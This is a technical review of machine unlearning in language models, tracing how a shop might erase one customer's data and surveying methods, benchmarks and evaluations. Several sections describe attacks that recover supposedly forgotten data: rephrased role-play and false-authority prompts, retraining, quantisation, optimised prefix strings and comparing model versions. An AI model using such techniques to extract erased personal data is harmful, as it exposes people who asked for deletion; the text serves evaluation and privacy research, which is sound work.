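*G* is a loss that falls as the model forgets the forget set *F*, and the methods differ mainly in how they define *G*. *L* is the ordinary training loss on the retain set *R*, here the other customers' chats. Ω grows as the parameters move from their original values *w*₀, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each term counts. A developer who no longer has the retain set must find a substitute or drop the second term. No term measures the distance to a model trained without Marta's message, so *J* can be low even if the result does not resemble such a model.

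### Gradient ascent and why it collapses

The simplest choice for *G* is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. Minimizing *J* then raises the loss on Marta's message, which is gradient ascent. But the loss on a word with probability *p* is −log *p*, which has no upper limit, so the procedure can keep raising it indefinitely.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributes the resulting damage to the size of the steps. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training raises the right word's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the word's probability, so the steps shrink as the model learns the word. Gradient ascent lowers the score by an amount proportional to the same quantity, so the steps grow as the model forgets. When "knee" has a probability of 95%, 1 − *p* is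 0.05. When the probability has dropped to 1%, it is 0.99, and the large steps keep changing parameters that the model needs for everything else.

In the experiments, the model's performance on other tasks soon dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. In the easiest test, gradient ascent gave its best result after six steps, and then the results got drastically worse, even with a retain term. A developer could stop early, but the best time to stop varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

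### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a technique that trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. NPO keeps only the worse answer, which is the text to forget. Its loss is the average over the forget set of

(2/β) · log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

where *p* is the probability that the current model gives the text, *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by 2(*p*/*p*₀)^β / (1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β), which acts as a brake. With β = 1, the brake works like this:

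| Probability of the text, compared with the original model | Force of each step, compared with gradient ascent |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 1 |
| one tenth | 0.18 |
| one hundredth | 0.02 |
| one thousandth | 0.002 |

As β approaches zero, the slowing effect disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic model, the parameters drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

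The retain term also helped with forgetting. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 brought the model closer to a retrained one on the forgotten questions, although a weight of 5 made the match worse. The team suspects that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it. The model then answers fluently but wrongly. This is harmless when the questions concern invented people, but an assistant that has forgotten Marta's knee operation may say instead that she broke her hip, a false statement about a real person's health.

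### Refusals, activations, subtraction and edits

Developers can avoid such invented answers by training the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to give that answer to questions about common knowledge too.

Other methods alter the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces to represent a text. RMU, first used on hazardous biological knowledge, disturbs the activations for texts in the forget set and preserves those for the retain set. The later layers then receive little usable information when someone asks about the forgotten subject.

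A developer can also train a copy of the model further on the data it should forget, then subtract the resulting change in parameters from the original model. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes this as arithmetic on "task vectors". The shop would fine-tune a copy of the assistant on Marta's message and subtract all or a fraction of the change from the assistant's parameters. In the toy model, whose one parameter stood at 4.5, another pass over Marta's record of 10 moves the copy to 7.25. Subtracting the difference of 2.75 from 4.5 gives 1.75, close to the target of 2. One step of gradient ascent gave the same result, so subtraction can depend on the order of training in the same way. Its advantage is that the fine-tuning reduces the model's error on the data, so it does not diverge as gradient ascent does. More elaborate versions first separate out the part of the difference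 that other tasks share and subtract only the rest.

Knowledge editing changes a single association, such as the one between Marta's name and her knee. The developer usually has to supply a replacement. In a well-known experiment, researchers replaced expressions from the Harry Potter books with generic ones and fine-tuned a model on the result. However, other facts may follow from the one being changed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask in *Position* whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Similarly, an assistant that no longer connects Marta with a knee operation might still give the date her surgeon removed the stitches.

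### What the model should say instead

With most of these methods, the developer chooses the new behaviour in advance: silence, a refusal, a wrong answer or an improbable one. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* that none of these is correct unless a retrained model would behave that way. Suppose an assistant trained without Marta's message would still complete "an operation on my left" with "knee" 30% of the time, because the shop sells knee braces. They prove that if a method forces that probability below 5%, the resulting model's predictions differ from the retrained model's by at least 25 percentage points. If the developer suppresses only Marta's exact sentence, the model can still paraphrase it. A wider ban blocks the paraphrases, but it also blocks answers that other customers' chats support.

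Their own method, EASE, tries to estimate what the forget set contributed to each prediction. It trains two small helper models. One learns the forget set together with similar texts from the retain set, and the other learns only the similar texts. For each possible next token, the system then calculates

new score = original score − β₁ · (score of the first helper) + β₂ · (score of the second helper)

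Much of what the helpers share cancels out, leaving roughly the forget set's contribution. The assistant's parameters stay unchanged. The shop would have to run both helpers for as long as it used the assistant, and it would have trained the first one on the message Marta wanted erased.

### TOFU and the meaning of "forget quality"

To test whether a method works, researchers need to know exactly where the model learned something. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, and fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Because the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning, and the team could produce a comparison model with little compute by fine-tuning on only the remaining authors.

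The benchmark does not simply count wrong answers. For each question about a forgotten author, it calculates a truth ratio:

*R* = (average probability of several false answers) / (probability of a reworded true answer)

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. One question asks for the genre of an author called Carmen Montenegro. The true answer is historical fiction, and one of the false ones is romance. If the model gives the true answer an adjusted probability of 0.6 and the false ones 0.3 on average, *R* is 0.5, which suggests that it still knows. Rewording matters because fine-tuning makes the exact original wording unusually probable.

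Forget quality is the *p*-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the truth ratios of the adjusted model with those of the model that never learned about the forgotten authors. The test measures the largest gap between the two distributions, and the *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the distributions were the same. Researchers usually take a value above 0.05 as success, since the test then finds no significant difference between the two models. A model that has forgotten too aggressively also fails, because its truth ratios differ from those of the model that never learned about the authors.

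A high score is easier to reach on a small forget set. Under the standard formula, the gap can reach about 30 percentage points before *p* falls to 0.05 with the 40 questions about two authors, but only about 10 with the 400 questions about 20 authors. The test also requires the comparison model, which the developer of a real system usually doesn't have, and a developer who had it could deploy it instead of adjusting the original.

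The second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts. One very bad result therefore pulls the whole score down.

### How the scores have changed

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 reached the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, even when forgetting only two authors. On the larger tasks, models with high forget quality had become unusable. One model, asked about an author's future plans, ended its answer with "running running running". In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, only NPO and its variants passed 0.05 with ten authors, and only NPO with a retain term passed with 20 while keeping most of the model's utility. Later in 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* introduced ULD, which subtracts a helper model's scores from the original model's, and reported a forget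 quality of 0.99 for two authors. In that paper's comparison, NPO reduced the model's utility by 17% on average.

In February 2026, *EvoMU* reported nearly complete forgetting of ten authors with good utility. Forgetting twenty authors remained "substantially more challenging". Some older methods damaged the model, while RMU kept it useful but forgot too little. In November 2026, Cong and colleagues reported that EASE had the best combined score in five of six main TOFU settings. On mixed questions, where forgotten and retained knowledge overlap, it leaked 22.2% less of the forgotten content than ULD.

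These results cannot be combined into a single ranking, because researchers use the same labels for different measures. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) also has a column headed "FQ", but it reports the percentage fall in a judged score for reworded questions about the forgotten authors. NPO reduced that score from 90.5 to 47.5, and a newer method reduced it to 37.5. Some of the remaining score may come from lucky guesses, but it suggests that a model can still answer many questions when they are reworded. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared toolkit for such tests, also switched to reworded questions, because TOFU tests models on the same questions used in training, which may make the methods look more effective than they are.

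*K-Bench* (2026) objects more broadly that a model that merely refuses to answer can achieve high forget quality. The early results only partly support this. Maini and colleagues trained models to say "I don't know", and these also failed the test, because the truth ratio depends on the probabilities the model assigns to given answers, not on the answer it generates. *K-Bench* is right, however, that TOFU uses only direct questions and cannot show whether the information would come out in some other way.

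### MUSE and the SemEval competition

MUSE, another 2024 benchmark, uses real news articles and books. It checks whether a model still reproduces the text, retains the facts in it or reveals that the text was in its training data. It also measures general usefulness and how well a method handles larger forget sets and repeated requests. Using real text makes the task more realistic, but it is less clear what the model should forget, because the books include Harry Potter, which a model can also learn about from Wikipedia. According to Yoon and colleagues, only the check for whether the model reveals its training data compares the adjusted model directly with a retrained one. For reproduction and factual knowledge, MUSE treats a lower score as better.

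*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition that comes closest to an erasure request. One of its three tasks was to make a model forget short biographies of invented people, including their birthdays, social security numbers, phone numbers, email addresses and home addresses. The other two used invented stories and real biographies from Wikipedia. The organisers fine-tuned two open models to memorise all of this. Teams submitted code, which the organisers ran on secret data within a time limit. If the organisers had released that data, a team could have retrained the model on only the data it was meant to keep (the retain set) and won without unlearning anything.

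The final score averaged three results: how well the model forgot and retained the right documents, how well it withstood a membership inference test, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, some of the results were:

| Team | Forgetting and retaining | Membership inference | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA (winner) | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
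| ZJUKLAB (second) | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU (third) | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| SHA256 (excluded) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

The team SHA256 would have won, but its model scored 0.275 on MMLU, little better than guessing. The organisers required at least 0.371, three quarters of the original model's score.

The second-placed team's results show how far the measures can disagree. Its model almost never gave the forgotten answers, yet the membership test could separate forgotten biographies from unseen ones almost perfectly. Ramakrishna and colleagues take this as a sign that the information was still partly in the parameters. But the score penalises an unusually high loss on the forgotten texts as much as an unusually low one, so the team may instead have pushed the forgetting so far that the texts stood out, the "Streisand effect" that Marino and colleagues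 describe. The team concluded in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) that membership tests and comparisons of wording are not enough to judge unlearning.

### Knowledge that disappears along with the target

A benchmark measures damage only on the questions it contains. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025), Ko, Just and colleagues searched for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards.

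They first had a language model write questions around keywords from the forget set. Then they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that made the adjusted model fail. An automatic judge graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the share of answers with the lowest grade, which usually meant gibberish or an unfinished sentence.

| Method | Questions near the forget set | Questions found by the search | MMLU accuracy, before and after |
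|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent held close to the original model | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPO with a retain term | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

The original models gave almost no such answers. After RMU removed knowledge of hazardous biology, the model could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine, although its exam score had hardly changed.

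The 98.7% comes from a search for failures in which the team kept only the questions with the worst results, so it is not a failure rate for ordinary use. For RMU, just 75 questions remained after filtering. The first column is a better guide to what users would notice, and its figures are still bad. The forget sets contained harmful or hazardous material, so the figures for forgetting one customer's message may be lower. But the cause would be the same. Tu, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) that the parameters that hold one concept also support unrelated abilities.

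The holes were hard to repair. When Ko and colleagues trained an adjusted model on the questions it had failed, it answered them better but also produced harmful content again, in 10% or 90% of cases depending on the training method. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and starting over, and over three rounds the share of failures near the forget set went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. After removing Marta's message, the shop should therefore test its assistant with questions about knees, braces and surgery before customers use it.

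### One request after another

Customers ask for erasure at different times, so each adjustment starts from a model that earlier adjustments have already changed. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent repeatedly to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A single request did little harm, but after 25 in a row the model had lost much of its accuracy on the retain set as well. A shop that handled its requests in monthly batches would make 25 adjustments in about two years.

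One cause is overlap between requests. If many customers want the shop to forget messages about late deliveries, each update makes the same common words less probable, until the assistant can hardly talk about deliveries. The parameters also drift further from their original values with every update. The team's system, FIT, skips passages that resemble earlier requests, unless a further test shows they contain something new. It uses a gentler method on texts that strongly affect the model, and changes only the layers that matter most for each request. With FIT, models withstood as many as 300 requests. But to recognise a repetition, the system must compare each new request with the earlier ones, so the shop would need to keep the erased messages or some numerical representation of them.

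Later updates might also bring back what earlier ones removed. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) tests for this by measuring forget quality across all requests after the last one.

### Near-copies of the same record

Besides Marta's message, the shop's file may contain a support agent's reply and a follow-up that repeat her details. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such cases by adding reworded versions of selected questions and answers to a training set and then removing only the originals. Gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors mostly left the knowledge from the reworded versions intact, so the model could still answer the original questions. In similar experiments with image models, even retraining from scratch did not help, because the near-copies were still in the data.

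The team regards this as a failure because they think unlearning should remove a record's entire influence. By the usual standard, it is acceptable for a retrained model to learn the same thing from the remaining data. Which view suits an erasure request depends on whose data the near-copies are. The agent's reply about Marta's knee is also Marta's personal data, so it belongs in the forget set. The assistant may keep what it learned from another customer's message about a similar operation, because that message is not her data. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the need to compile the forget set properly than of a flaw in the algorithms.

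### When a request names only a person

Marta will ask the shop to erase her data without saying which lines of the training file contain it. TOFU supplies the list of texts to forget, but Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding those texts is a separate problem in practice, and that finding a suitable retain set is just as hard. Xu and colleagues point out in their survey that a convenient forget set may leave out some of the records from which the model learned a fact.

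Even a complete search would not settle what the request covers. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a request to "forget Stephen King", which could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussions of the films. A private person's request is narrower, but the shop must still decide whether Marta's includes an anonymous knee brace review that she probably wrote.

A developer without the original texts can generate a substitute. Lizzo and Heck describe experiments in which a language model wrote synthetic forget sets for subjects such as biosecurity and fiction, and these worked nearly as well as sets compiled by experts. The method is less promising for a private individual. If the shop has its assistant list everything it can about Marta Lind, the list will mix memorized details with invented ones and may include facts about other people with her name. Training the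 assistant to forget the list could remove the wrong information and miss anything the prompts did not bring out.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, describe a system that recognises features such as age group in photographs of faces. Before any request to forget someone arrives, the system computes a summary of each person's photographs and stores it in a separate memory, which the model learns to use. To forget someone, the operator deletes that person's entry and briefly retrains the model, using one new photograph of the person and the data of everyone else. This was up to 54.8 times faster than full retraining, not counting the preparation.

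The method solves part of the problem, because the operator doesn't need the original photographs when someone asks to be forgotten. But the operator has to know from the start which photographs show whom, and Fan and colleagues treat the stored summaries as sensitive. The person must also supply another photograph. The team does not claim to guarantee that the rest of the model retains nothing, and it tested only image models. A similar system for the shop's chats would need an entry for each customer, but the engineers had removed the names from the file to protect those customers.

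### Whether to call it unlearning

Yoon and colleagues argue that most of this work should not be called unlearning. They would reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, and would judge success by how closely the resulting model resembles one retrained without that data. They would call the rest suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal, depending on its aim.

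Their main complaint is that some papers describe their goal as deleting data but report only that the model has stopped answering. Several have used TOFU without its retrained model, and RWKU, a benchmark for removing real-world knowledge, never had one. If the test only checks whether the model has stopped answering, a model that refuses every question does very well. A retrained model might do worse, since it can get some answers partly right by inference.

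They also point out that a model can learn more from training data than the data's content. Suppose a company trains a model, without permission, on another firm's worked solutions to mathematical problems. The model could refuse to repeat the solutions and still keep the skill it gained from them. In experiments with "poisoned" training data, which attackers design to cause misbehaviour, existing methods often fail to remove the misbehaviour, which confirms that the data's influence can outlast the adjustment. This argument applies more to a publisher's archive than to Marta's one message, which probably taught the assistant no general skill.

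One argument for the looser use is that it fits what people want when they ask a model to forget. Marta mainly wants to keep strangers from learning about her knee operation, so an assistant that reliably doesn't reveal it may be all she needs. Meeting the strict standard would not guarantee this, because a retrained model can still reveal the operation if another document mentions it, or invent a different one. The strict standard also relies on comparison with a retrained model, which nobody can afford to produce for the largest models. Because "unlearning" is already in wide use, researchers could keep the word and add a qualifier, such as "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning".

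Yoon and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that keeping information from users is valuable and often sufficient, but want researchers to test it as such. Where retraining is impossible, they suggest comparing the model with the best available substitute, such as a version saved before it was trained on the disputed data. They would also accept qualifiers if each came with a matching standard of evidence.

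That compromise suits erasure requests, because the same algorithm can serve either purpose. If the shop applies NPO to every text about Marta in its file and compares the result with a model never trained on them, it is trying to remove her data. If it applies NPO to invented questions about her and stops once the assistant no longer answers them, it has only suppressed the answers. A letter telling her that the assistant has "unlearned" her data could describe either case.

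## Testing whether the data is gone

A model that no longer answers questions about Marta may have lost the information, or may still contain it but not reveal it in response to ordinary questions. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors and then applied six unlearning methods to it. Two of the methods steer the model through its input without changing its parameters. With 20 authors to forget, the forget quality of these two methods fell to 0.006 and 0.001, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The other four methods adjust the parameters and scored much better, so the team attacked those.

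The attack used 40 questions about two authors the model was supposed to have forgotten. A second language model rephrased each question in eight styles, such as role play or a false claim of authority, and rewrote the prompts that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and the team counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Answers recovered |
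|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO (a simplified NPO) | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO (NPO plus training on plausible false answers) | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

The three methods with nearly perfect scores therefore reduced recovery by only 12 to 15 percentage points. Microsoft Research's announcement, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

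The recovery rates probably overstate how much information the models retained. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found the judge's verdict right in seven. One reply gave the jobs of an author's parents as architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer, yet the judge scored it 0.739. RMU's figure is especially doubtful because two of its three replies in the sample described a novelist as an expert on computer programming, and the judge scored them 0.189 and 0.213, on opposite sides of the threshold.

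The study also lacks a comparison with a model that never learned about the two authors. Its main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. But guessing can't explain every reply, because the NPO model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style.

Plain questions in seven other languages revealed much less, and 2.95% of replies counted as leaks. This test measured word overlap with the correct answer, so the percentage isn't comparable with those in the table.

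### Retraining on some facts to find others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without referring to prompts. Suppose Marta's operation could equally have been on her right knee. If unlearning has removed this detail, the final parameters should not depend on which knee it was. With *Y* for the true answer, θ for the parameters after training and *U* for the unlearning procedure, this means

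*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take facts that a model has supposedly forgotten, retrain it on four fifths of them (628 facts) and test it on the other 157. The facts are independent, so learning the date of one event does not help with the date of another. If the model now answers the remaining questions correctly, the information must have survived in its parameters.

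The tests used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For facts from pre-training, which included the dates of historical events, exam questions and hazardous knowledge, the unlearned models were retrained and reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, because the questions were multiple choice. For example, if the original model scored 60%, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score 52.8%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so retraining would have recovered 27.8 of the 35 points above guessing, or 79%.

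Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates.

The results were different for facts the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger trained it on the birth years of people with randomly generated names and then applied the unlearning methods. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. A model that had never learned these birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods had left little to recover.

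This is the closest of their tests to the shop's situation, because the assistant learned Marta's message by fine-tuning. It suggests that the shop may have an easier task than the developer of a base model. However, the result comes from a single dataset, and Gupta and colleagues recovered facts their models had also learned by fine-tuning. They did not test the two methods that did well here, though.

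A failed attack does not prove that the data is gone either. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the rest. To see how well their test detects hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some people's birth years but gave other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden years from 35% to 83%.

### Recovery after compression

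Developers often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. One method, quantisation, stores each parameter in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited set of values, of which there are only 16 with 4 bits. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.4 and 0.5. If training on Marta's message left a parameter at 0.42 and unlearning moved it to 0.44, quantisation rounds both numbers to 0.4, and the change made by unlearning is lost.

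Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the effect in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Models treated with unlearning methods that also try to preserve general performance kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After 4-bit quantisation, this rose to 83%. Rounding to 8 bits, which allows 256 values, made little difference.

Rounding a model's parameters can undo unlearning, partly because trying to preserve the model's performance keeps the changes to its parameters small. Larger changes survive rounding better but are more likely to damage the model. Pruning, which compresses a model by setting its smallest parameters to zero, can also undo unlearning if the changes are concentrated in those parameters.

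This kind of recovery can happen without an attacker. The shop's engineers could remove Marta's message, test the assistant, compress it to save money and release a version that produces the message again. So they have to test the compressed version that customers will use.

### Could the test have taught the model the answers?

Retraining and elaborate prompts both add information to a model. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests may therefore recover information the testers added.

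One result that has been questioned comes from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). After unlearning with RMU, a model answered 29.9% of questions about hazardous biology correctly. Fine-tuning it on just five examples from the retain set raised this to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. This looks like strong evidence that the knowledge was still there, provided the retain set contains no clues to the forget set.

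Feng and colleagues tested that assumption on the TOFU benchmark. They took a model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known any of the benchmark's invented authors, and trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy also rose significantly on questions they had held back. TOFU must therefore contain patterns that help a model guess, so a rise in accuracy after retraining does not always mean that old knowledge has returned.

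They raise a similar objection to an attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens to put in front of every question. With this string, an unlearned model answered about 55% of almost 1,300 biology questions correctly. Feng and colleagues compared the information needed to specify those answers with the amount the string can hold:

answers: 1,300 × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

string: 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

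Each answer takes 2 bits because there are four options, and 32,000 is roughly the number of tokens to choose from, so the string could in principle contain all the answers. To show that a prompt can carry such knowledge, the team optimised a prompt on a model they had trained heavily on the test questions. That prompt raised the accuracy of the model's ordinary version from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The string had enough room for the answers, but it did not necessarily contain them. The attackers had fitted it on fewer than ten examples, so it could have picked up the other answers only from a model that had learned them. This is possible, because their procedure used the original model's internal representations. If that is what happened, the objection matters mainly to researchers who want to know what remains in the parameters, since an attacker who has the original model can get the answers from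 it directly.

Feng and colleagues also found that results depend on the form of the question. The same string nearly restored accuracy when the model had to choose a letter, but helped little when the team scored the full text of each answer. They recommend that testers add as little information as possible and test the kinds of use they expect in practice, including open-ended answers.

Deeb and Roger anticipated the first objection by using independent facts. A model without prior knowledge scored 31.2%, which supports that choice. But that check covers only the invented birth years, where two of the three methods left little to recover. The 88% figure is for facts from pre-training, and it depends more on the argument that one such fact does not help a model guess another.

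### Tests that teach the model nothing

Later researchers have looked for hidden knowledge in ways that avoid this problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who both worked at Anthropic, examined publicly available models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

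The details come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. When they had to choose a letter, some models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. The test could not have taught the models the answers, because it involved no retraining or special prompt.

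Shone and Dunlap also examined how this knowledge was suppressed. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggered a disturbance that disrupted later calculations. In others, including those adjusted with gradient ascent and NPO, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and disappear shortly before the output. Each model had about 460,000 neurons, the processing units that its parameters connect. In several cases, restoring a few dozen of them to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

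*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its researchers used authors from the retain set to measure how unlearning generally shifts a model's activations, then reversed that shift in a model that had forgotten other authors. This recovered much of the forgotten information in several languages, although the correction was not based on the forgotten facts.

Knowledge can also come back during ordinary training. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes models that learned two sets of facts and then trained only on new ones. Their recall of the old facts collapsed, then recovered as training on the same new facts continued. These models had forgotten by accident rather than through unlearning, and in a pretrained language model the recovery occurred only under certain conditions. Still, Marta's details might reappear after the shop trains its assistant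 on unrelated chats, so testing only right after unlearning is not enough.

Personal details can also be recovered after unlearning. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering 97% of the postcodes that a model had supposedly forgotten in one experiment, by examining the model's probabilities for possible answers. The unlearning method NPO resisted this technique comparatively well, but a second technique showed that it had not fully removed the information either.

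Testers can also miss information that remains in a model if they ask only direct questions. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a fact may still be inferred from related facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared questions that need one fact with questions that combine several. With five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, answers to the combined questions were easier to recover for most of the models. The shop should therefore ask the model both what operation Marta had and which product would suit the customer at her address.

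None of these tests can rule out a better attack. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that the standard benchmarks use fixed questions, whereas an attacker with access to the model could tailor an attack to the unlearning method. It concludes that existing results cannot certify a model against such an attacker.

### Copying the outputs into a fresh model

If unlearning changes a model's behaviour but leaves the knowledge in its parameters, a developer could keep the behaviour and discard the parameters. Lee, Foote and colleagues tried this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) using distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher was an unlearned model, and the student started from random parameters. The student learned the teacher's visible behaviour but not its hidden knowledge, and further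 training brought the forgotten abilities back much more slowly than in the teacher.

In a related experiment, the team trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never had it. The outputs became similar, but a little fine-tuning restored the knowledge. Closely matching a retrained model on every test question, the standard many benchmarks aim for, therefore doesn't guarantee that the information is gone from the parameters.

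Starting from random parameters takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried starting from a copy of the unlearned model partly damaged with noise. More noise removed more of the hidden knowledge but required more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as resistant to recovery of that knowledge as a model retrained on filtered data, and it took 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining. These results came from small-scale language and arithmetic tasks.

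Even 60% of a large base model's original training cost is far too much to spend on one person's request. The shop could use the method on its assistant, but repeating the fine-tuning without Marta's message would be simpler. Distillation would also copy any of her details that the assistant still revealed after unlearning.

### What a comparison of two models reveals

Removing a record completely can reveal it to anyone who has the earlier version of the result. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its five employees, which is 42 thousand pounds. One employee has their data erased, and the company correctly publishes a new average of 40 for the remaining four. Neither figure reveals anyone's salary, but together they give

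5 × 42 − 4 × 40 = 210 − 160 = 50

so the deleted salary was 50 thousand pounds. The calculation is exact only because the company removed the record completely.

Linear models can leak in the same way. In certified removal, the Newton step calculates the new parameters *w*⁻ from the old ones, *w*\*, and the deleted record's slope, Δ. Someone who has both sets of parameters can reverse it:

Δ = *H*(*w*⁻ − *w*\*)

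For the salaries, the curvature *H* is 4, one for each remaining record, so Δ = 4 × (40 − 42) = −8. A salary *x* contributed a slope of 42 − *x* to the old average, and setting this equal to −8 again gives *x* = 50. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Bertran, Tang and colleagues recovered deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression models and extended the attack to other kinds of model, trained on tables and images.

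With more complex models, an attacker may learn only that someone's record was deleted. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* tested this by comparing a model's answers before and after retraining. In several cases, the comparison identified training records better than a membership test on the original model alone. The additional risk was greatest for models that generalised well, because they had revealed little about their training data before the deletion.

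Language models are vulnerable too. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) extracted deleted text by using the differences between the original model and one retrained without the forget set. In some cases, this succeeded twice as often as extraction from the original model alone. They tested the attack on TOFU, MUSE and a simulated set of medical records. Exact unlearning did not prevent the attack, because the attack compares the retrained model with the original.

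An attacker needs access to both versions of the model. This is easy when anyone can download the model's parameters, since old copies remain in circulation. The shop doesn't publish its assistant's parameters, but a customer could save the assistant's answers in May and ask the same questions again in July.

Certified removal doesn't solve this problem, because it only guarantees that the cleaned model resembles a retrained one. Training both versions with differential privacy limits what the comparison can reveal, but makes them somewhat less accurate. The shop can also handle requests in batches. If two of the five employees leave the data together and the remaining three earn 38 on average, the comparison reveals only that the two salaries add up to 96, but either of the two could subtract their own salary to find the other's.

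Some models reveal what they have forgotten even without a comparison. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack on models that refuse questions about the forgotten subject. The attack used the strength of the refusals to work out who or what the developer had removed. It identified the hidden names with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. Similarly, an assistant that discusses every customer's order except Marta's would reveal that she had asked for erasure.

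### Why the parameters cannot prove it

A developer might want to prove that a model contains nothing from Marta by handing over its parameters. This can't work, for the reason that Bourtoule and colleagues gave: different training data can lead to the same parameters. The toy model with one parameter shows how. Suppose it now processes two records at a time and moves halfway towards their average:

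| Batch | Average | Parameter before | Parameter after |
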